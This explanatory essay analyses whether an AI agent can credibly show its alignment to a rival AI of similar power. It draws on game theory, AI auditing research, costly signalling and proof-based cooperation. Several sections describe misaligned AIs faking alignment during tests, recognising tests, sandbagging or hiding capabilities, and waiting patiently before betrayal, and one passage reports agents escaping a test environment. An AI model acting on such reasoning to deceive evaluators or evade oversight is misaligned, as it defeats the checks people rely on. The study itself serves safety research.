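# Can an AI be credibly aligned when agents of similar power cannot verify its goals?

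## What it means to be credibly aligned in the eyes of an equal

AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems goals that fit the interests of those they affect. Most work on it takes the position of a developer examining its own system. Credible alignment is the narrower question of whether an AI system can give an outsider, another AI system of similar power, good reason to believe that it means no harm.

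Suppose two rival shipping companies each hand their operations to an AI agent. Each agent controls money, computers and contracts, and could wreck the other company's business in an afternoon. Neither company has a say in how the other trains or runs its agent. One agent messages the other that it will not attack, and the message is true. The recipient must decide what to do based only on the message and what it has seen the sender do before.

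The receiver is a *peer*, an agent of roughly equal capability and power to the sender, with no authority over the sender's training or operation. The message is a *self-report*, which is anything an AI says about its own goals, beliefs or intentions. The receiver must guess the sender's *type*, the game theorists' word for a hidden fact about an agent. Here the type is whether the sender is aligned, and how far.

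Being aligned, truthfully saying so, and being believed for good reason are separate. An AI's alignment depends on its goals, whether or not it reports them. A truthful report requires self-knowledge as well as honesty, since an AI that has misjudged its own goals can make a false report in good faith. The peer receiving the report also needs good grounds to believe it. A peer that trusts every friendly message would be right about an aligned sender only by luck, and could be deceived by an agent that sent the same message with different goals. Good grounds require *verification*, a check that does not rely on trusting the claimant and whose result would differ if the claim were false.

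### What a developer can do and a peer cannot

The company that trained an AI system can at least try to verify the system's goals. It has the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the system responds) and the training record, and it can retrain the system if it dislikes what it finds. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access an examiner can have. With black-box access, the examiner sends queries and reads the answers. White-box access includes the weights and internal activity, which lets the examiner mount stronger attacks, interpret the system's inner workings and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the training method, code, data and the developer's own test results. A rival's agent has black-box access at best, and often less, because it cannot run the other system through the same scenario a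 thousand times in a sealed test environment.

Without access to an AI's internals, a peer is less able to catch its lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to sort the replies of four large language models into lies and honest answers. They varied how much of each model's internals the detector could read, how many queries it got and how large it was. Access to a single hidden layer made the biggest difference, while more queries and a larger detector helped modestly. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training. A peer that sees only replies therefore lacks the access that helped most. It also lacks the labelled examples used to train the detectors, since nobody can give it a set of its rival's past statements about goals already sorted into true and false.

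Still, access to the weights helps less than one might think. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator searched test models for behaviours that researchers had planted in them, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It did best with elaborate black-box tools. Tools that read the internals raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and left it roughly flat on another. So part of the peer's difficulty comes from the limits of current science, which also hold back the developer. The training record may matter more. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data found a model's hidden objective, and a team that could only send queries did not.

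A developer can also set the terms under which its system operates. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who commits in advance to rewards and permissions that depend on what an AI reveals about itself in tests. A peer does not control these rewards and permissions, so most of the paper's positive results do not carry over. Its observation that capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited" still applies, since a strong system can fail a test on purpose but a weak system cannot pass for a strong one. Alignment can be faked, because a misaligned system can behave well for as long as the test lasts.

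In one example, the designer knows neither how capable the AI is nor how biased it is. If more capable systems are also less biased, the designer does as well as if it knew everything, because a high score also indicates good goals. If more capable systems are more biased, questioning the AI doesn't help, and the designer can only offer every system the same set of permitted actions. A peer faces the same limit, because a sender's display of skill is evidence of goodwill only if skill and goodwill go together.

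A competitor's AI is unlikely to get more access to an AI developer than human auditors do, and human auditors get little, even though they can sign contracts and visit offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of leading AI companies rest on public information and public products, and that developers have much influence over the timing, scope and publication of the rest. It defines four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and describes the top two as not yet feasible. Goyal and colleagues describe one investigation, held after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main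 model involved, and OpenAI could black out non-public information in their report.

Any finding would also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper on the legal liability of AI agents, adds that two copies of a model may have very different goals if their opening instructions differ. The peer would therefore have to check the specific agent it is dealing with, under that agent's current instructions. A peer trained on much the same data as the sender may also share its blind spots. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when firms use AI to verify AI, a checker with the same training is likely to accept a plausible falsehood.

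### How sure the peer has to be

An agent is *credibly aligned* when a peer, even if not certain, is confident enough in the agent's alignment, on good grounds, that the peer's best choice is to leave it alone or cooperate with it.

Write p for the probability, in the peer's eyes, that the sender is aligned. Suppose that the peer can act first and disable the sender, at a cost c that includes everything it loses by doing so, such as the trade the two might have had. If it holds back and the sender turns out to be misaligned, the sender attacks and the peer loses H. Acting first costs c for certain. Holding back costs H with probability 1 − p, or (1 − p)H on average. The peer does better to hold back when

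(1 − p)H < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/H.

With c = 10 and H = 100, p must exceed 0.9. If an attack would instead cause a loss of 1,000, p must exceed 0.99. If the two agents share only a small task on which the peer could lose 20, p need only exceed 0.5. The same evidence can therefore make a sender credible for a minor joint task but not for shared control of a data centre. *How to Count AIs* describes agents that "hedge and protect" when unsure of each other's intentions and share more permissions as their confidence grows.

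The formula assumes that a first strike always works, but between equals it often will not. If a misaligned sender survives the strike half the time and then does its damage anyway, striking removes only half of the danger, and the bar in the first example falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The bar falls by the same amount if a misaligned sender would attack only half the time, for example because it fears retaliation. Equal power therefore helps the sender somewhat. A vastly stronger agent would lose almost nothing by disabling the sender, so c would be near zero and the bar close to 1.

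The assumption that an aligned sender never attacks is shakier. The sender also has doubts about the peer, and if it expects a strike, it may strike first in self-defence even if its goals are kind. The peer therefore has to estimate how likely the sender is to hold back, which depends partly on what the sender believes about the peer.

### Partly aligned and probably aligned

"Ninety per cent aligned" can describe two different situations. In *partial alignment*, the agent certainly gives others' welfare some weight α, more than 0 but less than the full weight of 1. An agent with α = 0.5 treats a loss of 100 to its peer like a loss of 50 to itself, so it will pass up a gain of 40 that would cause that loss but take a gain of 60. In *probabilistic alignment*, the agent is either aligned or not, and others can only assign a probability to its being aligned, the p of the formula above. *Some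 Simple Economics of AGI* treats alignment as a matter of degree, a quantity between 0 and 1 that declines as people lose the ability to check what AI systems do.

The payoffs in Bergemann and colleagues' model make the contrast exact. The designer wants an action to match the state of the world and loses the square of any error. If an AI knows the state, is free to act, and aims off target by a bias b, the designer loses b². A known bias of 1 therefore causes a loss of 1. An AI with a 99% chance of no bias and a 1% chance of a bias of 10 causes the same loss on average, but it needs a different remedy. A constant correction can offset the known bias. When the bias is uncertain, a correction fitted to its average of 0.1 would barely restrain a biased AI and would push an unbiased one off target, so the designer gains more by finding out which AI it has. Bergemann and colleagues therefore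 separate the average bias from the uncertainty about it. They find that reducing one complements reducing the other, so better knowledge of an AI's bias is worth more when the average bias is already small.

The difference between partial and probable alignment affects what a peer can achieve with evidence and threats. Better evidence can raise or lower p, but it makes no difference when everybody already knows the agent's α. *Deterrence*, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains from it, also works differently in the two cases. A threat adds to the restraint that a partly aligned agent certainly has. If the agent is only probably aligned, a threat matters only if the agent is in fact misaligned, and then it has no goodwill to add to.

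### Origins in the study of war

Political scientists studied this problem between states long before researchers raised it for AI. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. In his example, two players can either agree on a split of $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. Fearon found two convincing reasons why states may still fail to agree on such a split: private information and commitment problems. He was less convinced by a third explanation, that some disputed things cannot be divided, which Powell (2006) later reclassified as a commitment problem.

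States know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and this private information causes wars because states can gain by misrepresenting it. In Fearon's model, one state can make an announcement that doesn't directly affect its payoff, which game theorists call *cheap talk*. The announcement changes neither the rival's demand nor the risk of war, unless the rival picks its demands at random. If a statement led the rival to demand less, every state would make it regardless of its resolve, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

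Listeners who expect bluffing discount true statements too. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Berlin had already dismissed such talk as bluster. Japan's leaders in 1904 had good private reasons to rate their army higher than the Russians did, but the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and proving it would have revealed the plan of attack. Fearon's states exaggerate their readiness to fight, whereas a misaligned AI would exaggerate its harmlessness, but an aligned AI would have the same difficulty being believed. In Fearon's account, one way out is a *costly signal*. For an AI, that would be an action that an aligned agent could accept the consequences of taking, but that would set back a misaligned agent's goals too much to be worth imitating.

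Commitment problems arise even when nobody hides anything. A *commitment* binds one's future action in a way that others can see and believe. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who cannot make one. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Each knows this about the other, and there is no sheriff to enforce a truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. In Fearon's model, no peace can hold if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the prize. For example, if striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, and war costs each side 15% of the prize, the 40-point advantage exceeds the combined costs of 30 points. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. He expects first-strike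 advantages to make war more likely by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

Fearon's two mechanisms roughly match the two readings of imperfect alignment. Probabilistic alignment is a case of private information, and the remedy is evidence that the other side can trust. Partial alignment creates a commitment problem. Even when the agent's α is common knowledge, it may still gain by breaking its word, so the remedy has to change the consequences of doing so. An agent known to give the peer's welfare full weight would avoid the gunslingers' problem altogether, because it would not want to shoot.

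In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because, he argues, strategic models don't apply when one side is so much more powerful, as when people step on ant-hills. This makes his analysis a fair starting point for agents of similar power.

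Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win a war. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, the weapons and battlefield would be new, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI systems to learn from. AI systems are opaque, behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, are physically different from humans, and make decisions on a different time scale. The two sides may also reason differently from the same data, humans may be overconfident, and bluffing works better when so much is already uncertain.

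Several of these reasons weaken between two AI systems, since both run on silicon, both decide fast, and they may well analyse data alike. The opacity, the poor tests and the lack of a record remain. Most of the reasons concern the chance of victory, and only opacity and unpredictable behaviour bear directly on an AI's goals. Goldstein assumes that the AI's goals conflict with humanity's, so his model doesn't address whether to believe a friendly AI. A peer has to decide that as well as work out who would win.

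## Theory: what words and costly actions can reveal about goals

In the earlier example with c = 10 and H = 100, the peer would leave the sender alone only if p exceeded 0.9. Suppose p starts at 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The peer multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an aligned agent would produce the evidence divided by the chance that a misaligned agent would.

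An aligned agent would say "I am aligned", but so would a misaligned agent that wants the peer to lower its guard. If both are certain to say it, the ratio is 1 and the peer's estimate stays at 0.6, even when the statement is true and sincere. Repeating the statement or wording it better doesn't help, because a misaligned agent can do the same.

Now suppose the agent passes a test that 95% of aligned agents and 30% of misaligned agents pass. This multiplies the odds that it is aligned by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, raising them to 4.75 to 1. The probability is then 0.83, still below the required 0.9. A second, independent pass raises it to 0.94. Reaching 0.99, the threshold for a possible loss of 1,000, takes four independent passes. Failing the first test would have cut the probability from 0.6 to about 0.1.

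These figures assume that the passes are independent, and they may well not be. A misaligned agent that passed because it recognised the test will probably recognise the next one too. If every agent that passes once always passes, further passes add no information, and the estimate stays at 0.83 even after a hundred. In a milder case, a fifth of misaligned agents recognise the test and always pass, while the rest pass one time in eight. Misaligned agents still pass 30% of the time overall, but a second pass raises the estimate only to 0.86. The peer therefore learns more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one. The pass rates here are invented, and only experiments can show how accurately AI systems report on themselves.

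### When cheap talk does inform

Talk can carry information when the sender and the receiver want partly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number that the receiver doesn't. The two prefer somewhat different responses to that number by the receiver. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in.

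Suppose the two shipping agents share a port. The sender needs some share of the port's capacity, and any share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The peer would like to give up exactly what the sender needs, but the sender would like 0.1 more than that. If the peer believed exact figures, the sender would add 0.1 to each of them, and the peer would soon stop believing them. The peer can believe the sender if it says only "low" when it needs less than 0.3 and "high" when it needs more. The peer then gives up the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that needs exactly 0.3 would like to get 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. Senders that need less prefer the low amount and senders that need more prefer the high one, so no sender gains by lying. If the sender wanted 0.25 or more above its need, no dividing line would keep it honest, and the peer would learn nothing from its messages.

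Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver does better on average as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating. In a related model from *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026), a sender whose interests fully match the receiver's reveals everything, and a sender with completely opposed interests reveals nothing.

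Between those extremes, a biased sender may help a little. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a receiver that wants to guess a string of ones and zeros correctly and an AI that wants it to guess "one" as often as possible. The AI's messages can raise the receiver's payoff to at most one and a half times what it would get by guessing alone, and they barely help when the digits are nearly independent of one another. Both of these newer models let the sender commit in advance to a way of reporting, so talk between peers that cannot do this may convey less.

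All three models also assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants and lacks only some other fact, whereas a self-report about goals is meant to tell the receiver what the sender wants. Admissions of fault can still be informative. An agent with α = 0.5 that knows it is unreliable at pricing fuel contracts has a reason to warn its peer, since it shares half of the peer's loss. A hostile agent would have less reason to do so, so the warning should raise p a little. This stops working if misaligned agents start admitting small faults to gain trust for something larger.

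### What a signal has to cost

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says that agents without enough common interest may have to rely on costly signals. The classic example is the economist Michael Spence's model of education, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies to AI. In the model, an employer cannot see which applicants are able. If education costs the less able sufficiently more than it costs the able, only the able find it worth getting, and the employer can infer ability from the diploma.

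For an AI agent, let B be what the agent gains if the peer trusts it, and k what the signal costs it. The signal separates the types if

k < B for an aligned agent, and k > B for a misaligned agent.

The two types can differ in k, in B or in both. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) describes the two basic cases, in which the types have either the same benefit but different costs or the same cost but different benefits.

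A misaligned agent usually gains more from being trusted than an aligned agent does, which makes it harder for the aligned agent to prove itself with a costly signal. Suppose trust is worth 10 to an aligned agent because it can then trade with the peer. A misaligned agent gets the same trade plus the chance of a surprise attack worth 40, so trust is worth 50 to it. If the signal costs both agents the same, it must cost more than 50 to deter the misaligned agent, but the aligned agent would accept a cost of at most 10. The signal therefore has to cost a misaligned agent more, for example 60 when it costs an aligned agent 5.

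The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this logic to states in his theory of costly reassurance. A state that only wants security makes a concession that a state planning an attack would be afraid to make, because the concession would weaken its attack. The concession must also be small enough that the peaceful state can survive if the other side exploits it.

### Would a patient impostor pay too?

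Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory to a harder case by asking how the United States could reassure its rivals if powerful AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against everyone. An aggressive state in that position could make the sacrifices needed to reassure its rivals now, then attack once it had the advantage. Between equals, an attacker usually has less to gain because its rival can still hit back, but the same reasoning about patience applies.

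**Giving up resources.** An agent might delete some of its computing capacity or give money away. Patell and Guest call this a sunk cost, because the resources are gone whatever the agent does later, so losing them doesn't change its later incentives to attack. Payments spread over time have the same weakness. In their analysis, an aggressive actor gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive strike, so it would always make these sacrifices too.

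What the agent gives up matters more than how much it gives up. An agent that never meant to attack loses little by destroying a tool that is useful only for surprise attack, while one that did loses a lot. But most of what an AI agent would attack with, such as general skill at finding flaws in software, is also useful for defence and ordinary work. The peer must also be able to tell that no copy of the tool remains.

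Effort is an even weaker signal than money. A long, thoughtful account of one's values might once have shown that the writer cared, but AI can now produce one with little effort. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) models a professor who writes recommendation letters for strong and typical students. The effort of writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4. When an AI assistant reduces that loss to 1, employers take strong letters into account one time in six instead of two times in three. For a strong student, the professor's expected payoff falls from about 2.7 to 0.7. The professor would do better to promise never to use the assistant, but cannot make the promise believable.

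**Accepting limits.** An agent could let its peer veto some of its actions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* similarly suggests that a supervised AI's willingness to ask for human input could signal alignment, because a less aligned AI loses more when the human's choice replaces its own. But a strategic AI could ask often about matters where it agrees with the human and act alone where it disagrees. An agent could mislead its peer the same way if the peer only counted the vetoes it was offered. To prevent this, the peer would have to choose which actions the veto covers, but it has no authority to insist on that.

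A stronger limit removes the ability to do harm altogether. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and regard it as the most reassuring option if others can verify it. To do so, rivals would have to confirm that the known systems lack the dangerous ability or inclination and that no secret systems exist. Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes a system refuse harmful requests. A limited system could also help build a successor without the limit.

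An agent can also deposit assets with a third party, getting them back if it behaves and losing them if it attacks. The deposit costs an aligned agent almost nothing, while a misaligned agent must either lose it or give up the attack. Patell and Guest count these "reducible costs" among the more promising signals, though the deposit must be worth more than the agent would gain by attacking. The two AI agents would need a third party that both trust and that could keep the assets even after an attack.

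A long record of good behavior can rule out an impatient misaligned agent but not a patient one. Suppose a misaligned agent could cheat its peer today for a gain of 5, which would end all trust, or behave well for 20 rounds and then carry out a betrayal worth 100. If each round of delay reduces the betrayal's value to the agent by 5%, the later betrayal is worth about 36 today, so the agent waits. If each round reduces it by 15%, the betrayal is worth only about 4 today, so the agent cheats now.

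An AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon has a reason to be impatient, unless it expects its successor to share its goals. A record is also stronger evidence of an agent's goals if the agent passed up chances to gain from harming its peer than if it never had such chances. Patell and Guest give two reasons why even a sincere record may stop predicting what an agent will do: the agent may gain much more power, or its goals may change. A state's goals can change when its leaders do, and an AI's can change overnight if its developer retrains it or gives it new instructions.

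Patell and Guest leave room for reassurance, since a rival that is already unsure whether the danger is real may need only a modest increase in confidence to hold back. The same is true of a peer judging whether another agent is aligned. If the peer is 85% confident and requires 90%, it needs only evidence that an aligned agent would be about 1.6 times as likely to produce as a misaligned one.

### Why an aligned agent might hide its strength

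*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that an AI concealing what it can do is not necessarily a sign of bad intentions. The paper is mainly about how aligned an AI must be once humans lose their leverage over it, but Proposition 6 concerns what evaluations reveal before then.

In the game, chance decides whether an AI is highly capable and, independently, whether it is aligned. A highly capable AI can show its ability or accept a lower payoff to hide it, and evaluators catch some of the AIs that hide their ability. Humans see the result and either halt the AI or let it continue.

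Suppose that 60% of AIs are aligned. Humans who let a highly capable AI continue gain 10 if it is aligned and lose 40 if it is not. They lose 10 on average, so they halt any AI they know to be highly capable. The AI gains 20 if it continues and loses 2 if it hides its ability, and evaluators catch one hider in five. An AI that shows its ability gets nothing, while one that hides it gets 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 on average, so both types hide. The aligned AI has an extra reason to hide, because it also values the good it would do for humans. As a result, 80% of capable aligned AIs and 80% of capable misaligned ones get low scores. The likelihood ratio is again 1, so evaluators learn nothing about the AI's goals from a low score or from discovering a hidden ability.

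Mohseni proves this for every equilibrium in which nobody randomises, provided that an AI loses little enough by hiding and highly capable AIs are not too common. If a weak AI is worth 5 to humans in the example, highly capable AIs can make up at most about 38% of all AIs. Above that share, humans would no longer trust a low score.

A peer that might strike first against a dangerous rival is in much the same position as the humans in Mohseni's paper, and an aligned agent that fears such a strike has the same reason to hide its strength. Two agents that know they are roughly equal have less to hide overall, but either could still conceal a particular ability, such as a way to break into the other's servers.

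The result depends on hiding being equally burdensome for both types. If training had made only aligned AIs so averse to deceit that they would rather be halted than hide, concealment would be strong evidence of misalignment. The result also depends on capability and alignment being independent. Bergemann and colleagues drop that assumption and find that sandbagging (deliberately scoring low) benefits an AI only where a lower score leads to looser limits. In Mohseni's model, humans create that incentive by halting strong AIs and letting weak ones continue. Besides the cases where bias steadily rises or falls with capability, Bergemann and colleagues consider one where moderately capable AIs are the most biased. The best policy there sets the same limits for a broad middle range of AIs and looser limits for those that prove they are extremely capable. Mohseni likewise advises against basing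 the decision to halt on capability alone. A peer could follow that advice by not treating strength as a reason to attack, but its rival would have to believe it was sincere.

### Tests that an agent cannot tell from reality

The second pass in the opening example added nothing if the agent could recognise the test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how much better a tester does when the agent cannot recognise it. A principal, who decides whether to deploy the AI, gives it simulated tasks before the real one. The principal wipes the AI's memory between tasks, so the AI never knows whether the current task is real.

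A misaligned AI now does best by randomising, because the principal never deploys it if it always behaves badly, and it never gets what it wants if it always behaves well. Suppose that deployment is worth 3 to it when it behaves badly and −1 when it behaves well. It will never behave well more than three-quarters of the time, since deployment would then have a negative expected value. If the principal deploys only AIs with a perfect score, the misaligned AI does best with one test by behaving well 37.5% of the time. With ten tests it behaves well 68% of the time in each, but passes all ten only about 2% of the time. An aligned AI always passes. If the principal initially puts the probability that the AI is aligned at 0.6, one pass raises that estimate to 0.8 and ten passes raise it to nearly 0.99.

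Chen and colleagues call this screening, because it keeps the misaligned AI from being deployed. The same uncertainty can also discipline a misaligned AI, making it behave well some of the time after deployment. If the principal gains enough from good behaviour, it may prefer to deploy both types and set a lower pass mark that keeps the misaligned AI behaving well nearly three-quarters of the time. The principal must commit to that pass mark in advance, whereas screening works without commitment. Screening also works if the AI gets clues about whether a task is real, as long as no clue makes it certain.

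A peer has almost none of the powers involved. It cannot wipe the other agent's memory, copy it or build a convincing imitation of its whole situation. It could leave out bait, such as a server that looks unguarded, and watch whether the other agent breaks in. The nearest equivalent in the paper is a principal that runs a random number of tests on an AI with an intact memory. That works if the principal can commit to its testing plan. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, the principal does no better than if it ran no tests and relied on its prior estimate, because the misaligned AI behaves well until it reaches a task that it knows must be real. The peer's best hope is that the rival's developer, or an outside tester with the developer's permission, runs the memory-wiping tests and reports the results honestly.

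### Relying on an agent without knowing its type

Another approach is to limit the damage that a misaligned agent could do. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who uses an AI's advice to decide which patients to treat. The designer knows that the treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who is helped, loses 1 for each who is harmed, and gets 0 for each patient left untreated.

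The designer gives the AI an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients whom treatment would help. An aligned AI says so, and the designer earns 0.4 per patient on average. A misaligned AI says that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. Since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the lie fits everything the designer knows. The designer then treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6 per patient on average. Treating nobody would have earned 0, so in this example the designer does better on average by relying on the AI only if the probability that it is aligned is above 0.6.

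A designer who is less confident can let the AI influence fewer decisions. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out only 1% of them, a lie can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. The protection weakens when needs are evenly balanced. If half of all patients need treatment, a misaligned AI can get the designer to treat either the 1% or the other 99%.

Fudenberg and Liang's designer controls what the AI sees, which a peer cannot do to an agent that collects its own data. But a peer does decide how many of its own choices depend on what the other agent says. Reducing that number lowers H, so a peer at 0.6 could already take part in the small joint task of the earlier example, where the threshold was 0.5. Of the models in this section that involve tests or delegation, this is the one in which a peer can do the most alone.

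### When honest information backfires

Honesty can also harm the side it is meant to help. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that advises a defender in a contest with an attacker. If the AI cannot tell the two apart, it gives both the same advice. Their main theorem concerns zero-sum contests, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It shows that advice that always lets the defender work out its best strategy also lets the attacker work out its own, if the attacker has at least the defender's computing power and can solve systems of linear equations. An agent that publishes details of its defences to reassure friendly peers faces the same problem, since hostile peers can read them too.

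Outside zero-sum contests, an informed AI whose goal is to help the defender can leave the defender worse off than having no AI. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker cannot tell which. Without the AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. An AI that can publicly prove the defender's strength does so whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

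Private advice can also backfire. In a second example, the defender can guess the state of the world or decline to guess, and it loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without the AI, the defender declines, the attacker responds to that, and the defender gets 3. Once the attacker knows that an AI will tell the defender the right answer, the attacker switches to an action that leaves the defender with 2. In both examples, the defender would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. A mere promise of silence fails because, once the AI has seen the facts, it does better by speaking whenever they are favourable.

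The same thing could happen with proofs of alignment. Economists distinguish cheap talk from verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in verifiable disclosure, agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a peer initially puts the probability that an agent is aligned at 0.6, and then half of all aligned agents gain a way to prove their alignment and use it. The silent agents would be the other aligned agents, who make up 30% of all agents, and the misaligned ones, who make up 40%. The peer's estimate for a silent agent would fall to 0.43, although nothing about that agent had changed.

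## Theory: what inspecting another agent can and cannot prove

A peer can learn about an agent's goals only indirectly from costly signals and tests. A software agent could offer more direct evidence by letting the peer read its code. If the peer could work out from the code what the agent will do, it would not have to trust the agent's word.

Game theorists study this idea with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. If the two shipping agents play it once, cooperating means leaving the other's systems alone and defecting means attacking them. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Attacking earns an agent 1 more whatever the other does, so two selfish agents that cannot inspect each other both attack and each get 0.

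An agent with enough goodwill to give the other's payoff a weight α of more than one-third prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, so it escapes the dilemma by itself. With α = 0.5, for example, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 + 1 = 3 to it, while attacking one is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The results below are about agents with less goodwill or none.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

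*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions directly. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

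The same method supports unequal bargains, because a single program can contain different instructions for the first and second players. If the first must always cooperate and the second must cooperate half the time, the first gets 0.5 on average and the second gets 2.5. Both still do better than the 0 they would get by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game, programs of this kind can support every outcome of the players' strategies that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. Reading each other's code therefore makes agreements possible but doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

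All this assumes that each program can read the other's complete text, that the computer runs exactly the text shown, and that every program reaches a decision. Tennenholtz ensures the last by using a programming language without loops. The exact-copy program also checks only whether the two texts match, which reveals nothing about the other's goals, and the texts of two rivals' agents would almost never match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would defect even against a copy of itself with an added comment, although the comment doesn't change what the copy does.

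### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced text matching with mathematical proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Arithmetic is enough because whole numbers can encode both programs and proofs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

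Each of two FairBots needs a proof about the other's action, which depends on a proof about its own. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this circularity. If a system of axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can also prove S. A system can therefore prove such a statement only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows.

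1. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".
2. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. The axioms can prove step 3 from the texts of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove "A and B".
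5. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The two programs can differ in their text, programming language and, within limits, axioms. But they still need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, a requirement Barasz and colleagues call notably artificial. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

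The proof does not require either agent to be aligned. It covers one action in one game, and a FairBot whose owner wants only its own 2 points proves its cooperation as well as any other. That may be enough for a peer deciding whether to hold back, because the peer cares about what the agent will do. But the proof does not cover what the agent will do outside that game.

An agent that proves it would never fight back reassures a fearful peer, but it can also lead a selfish one to exploit it, since the selfish agent can attack without retaliation. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could score 3 by attacking it, and Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but attacks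 the unconditional cooperator.

### When proofs have to be short

The original FairBot may search through proofs without end. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls agents with infinite time and memory physically impossible and studies programs that search only proofs of up to k characters. One of them, DUPOC, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When k is 10, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof is longer than ten characters. When k is a billion, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

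In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when such programs meet and checked the results by computer. If k is large enough, two copies of the suspicious DUPOC cooperate. Two copies of the lenient CUPOD attack each other, because Löb's theorem now applies to the proofs of defection they look for. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC attacks and CUPOD cooperates. The programs are only a few lines long, but someone who read them without working through the logic would probably predict the wrong outcomes.

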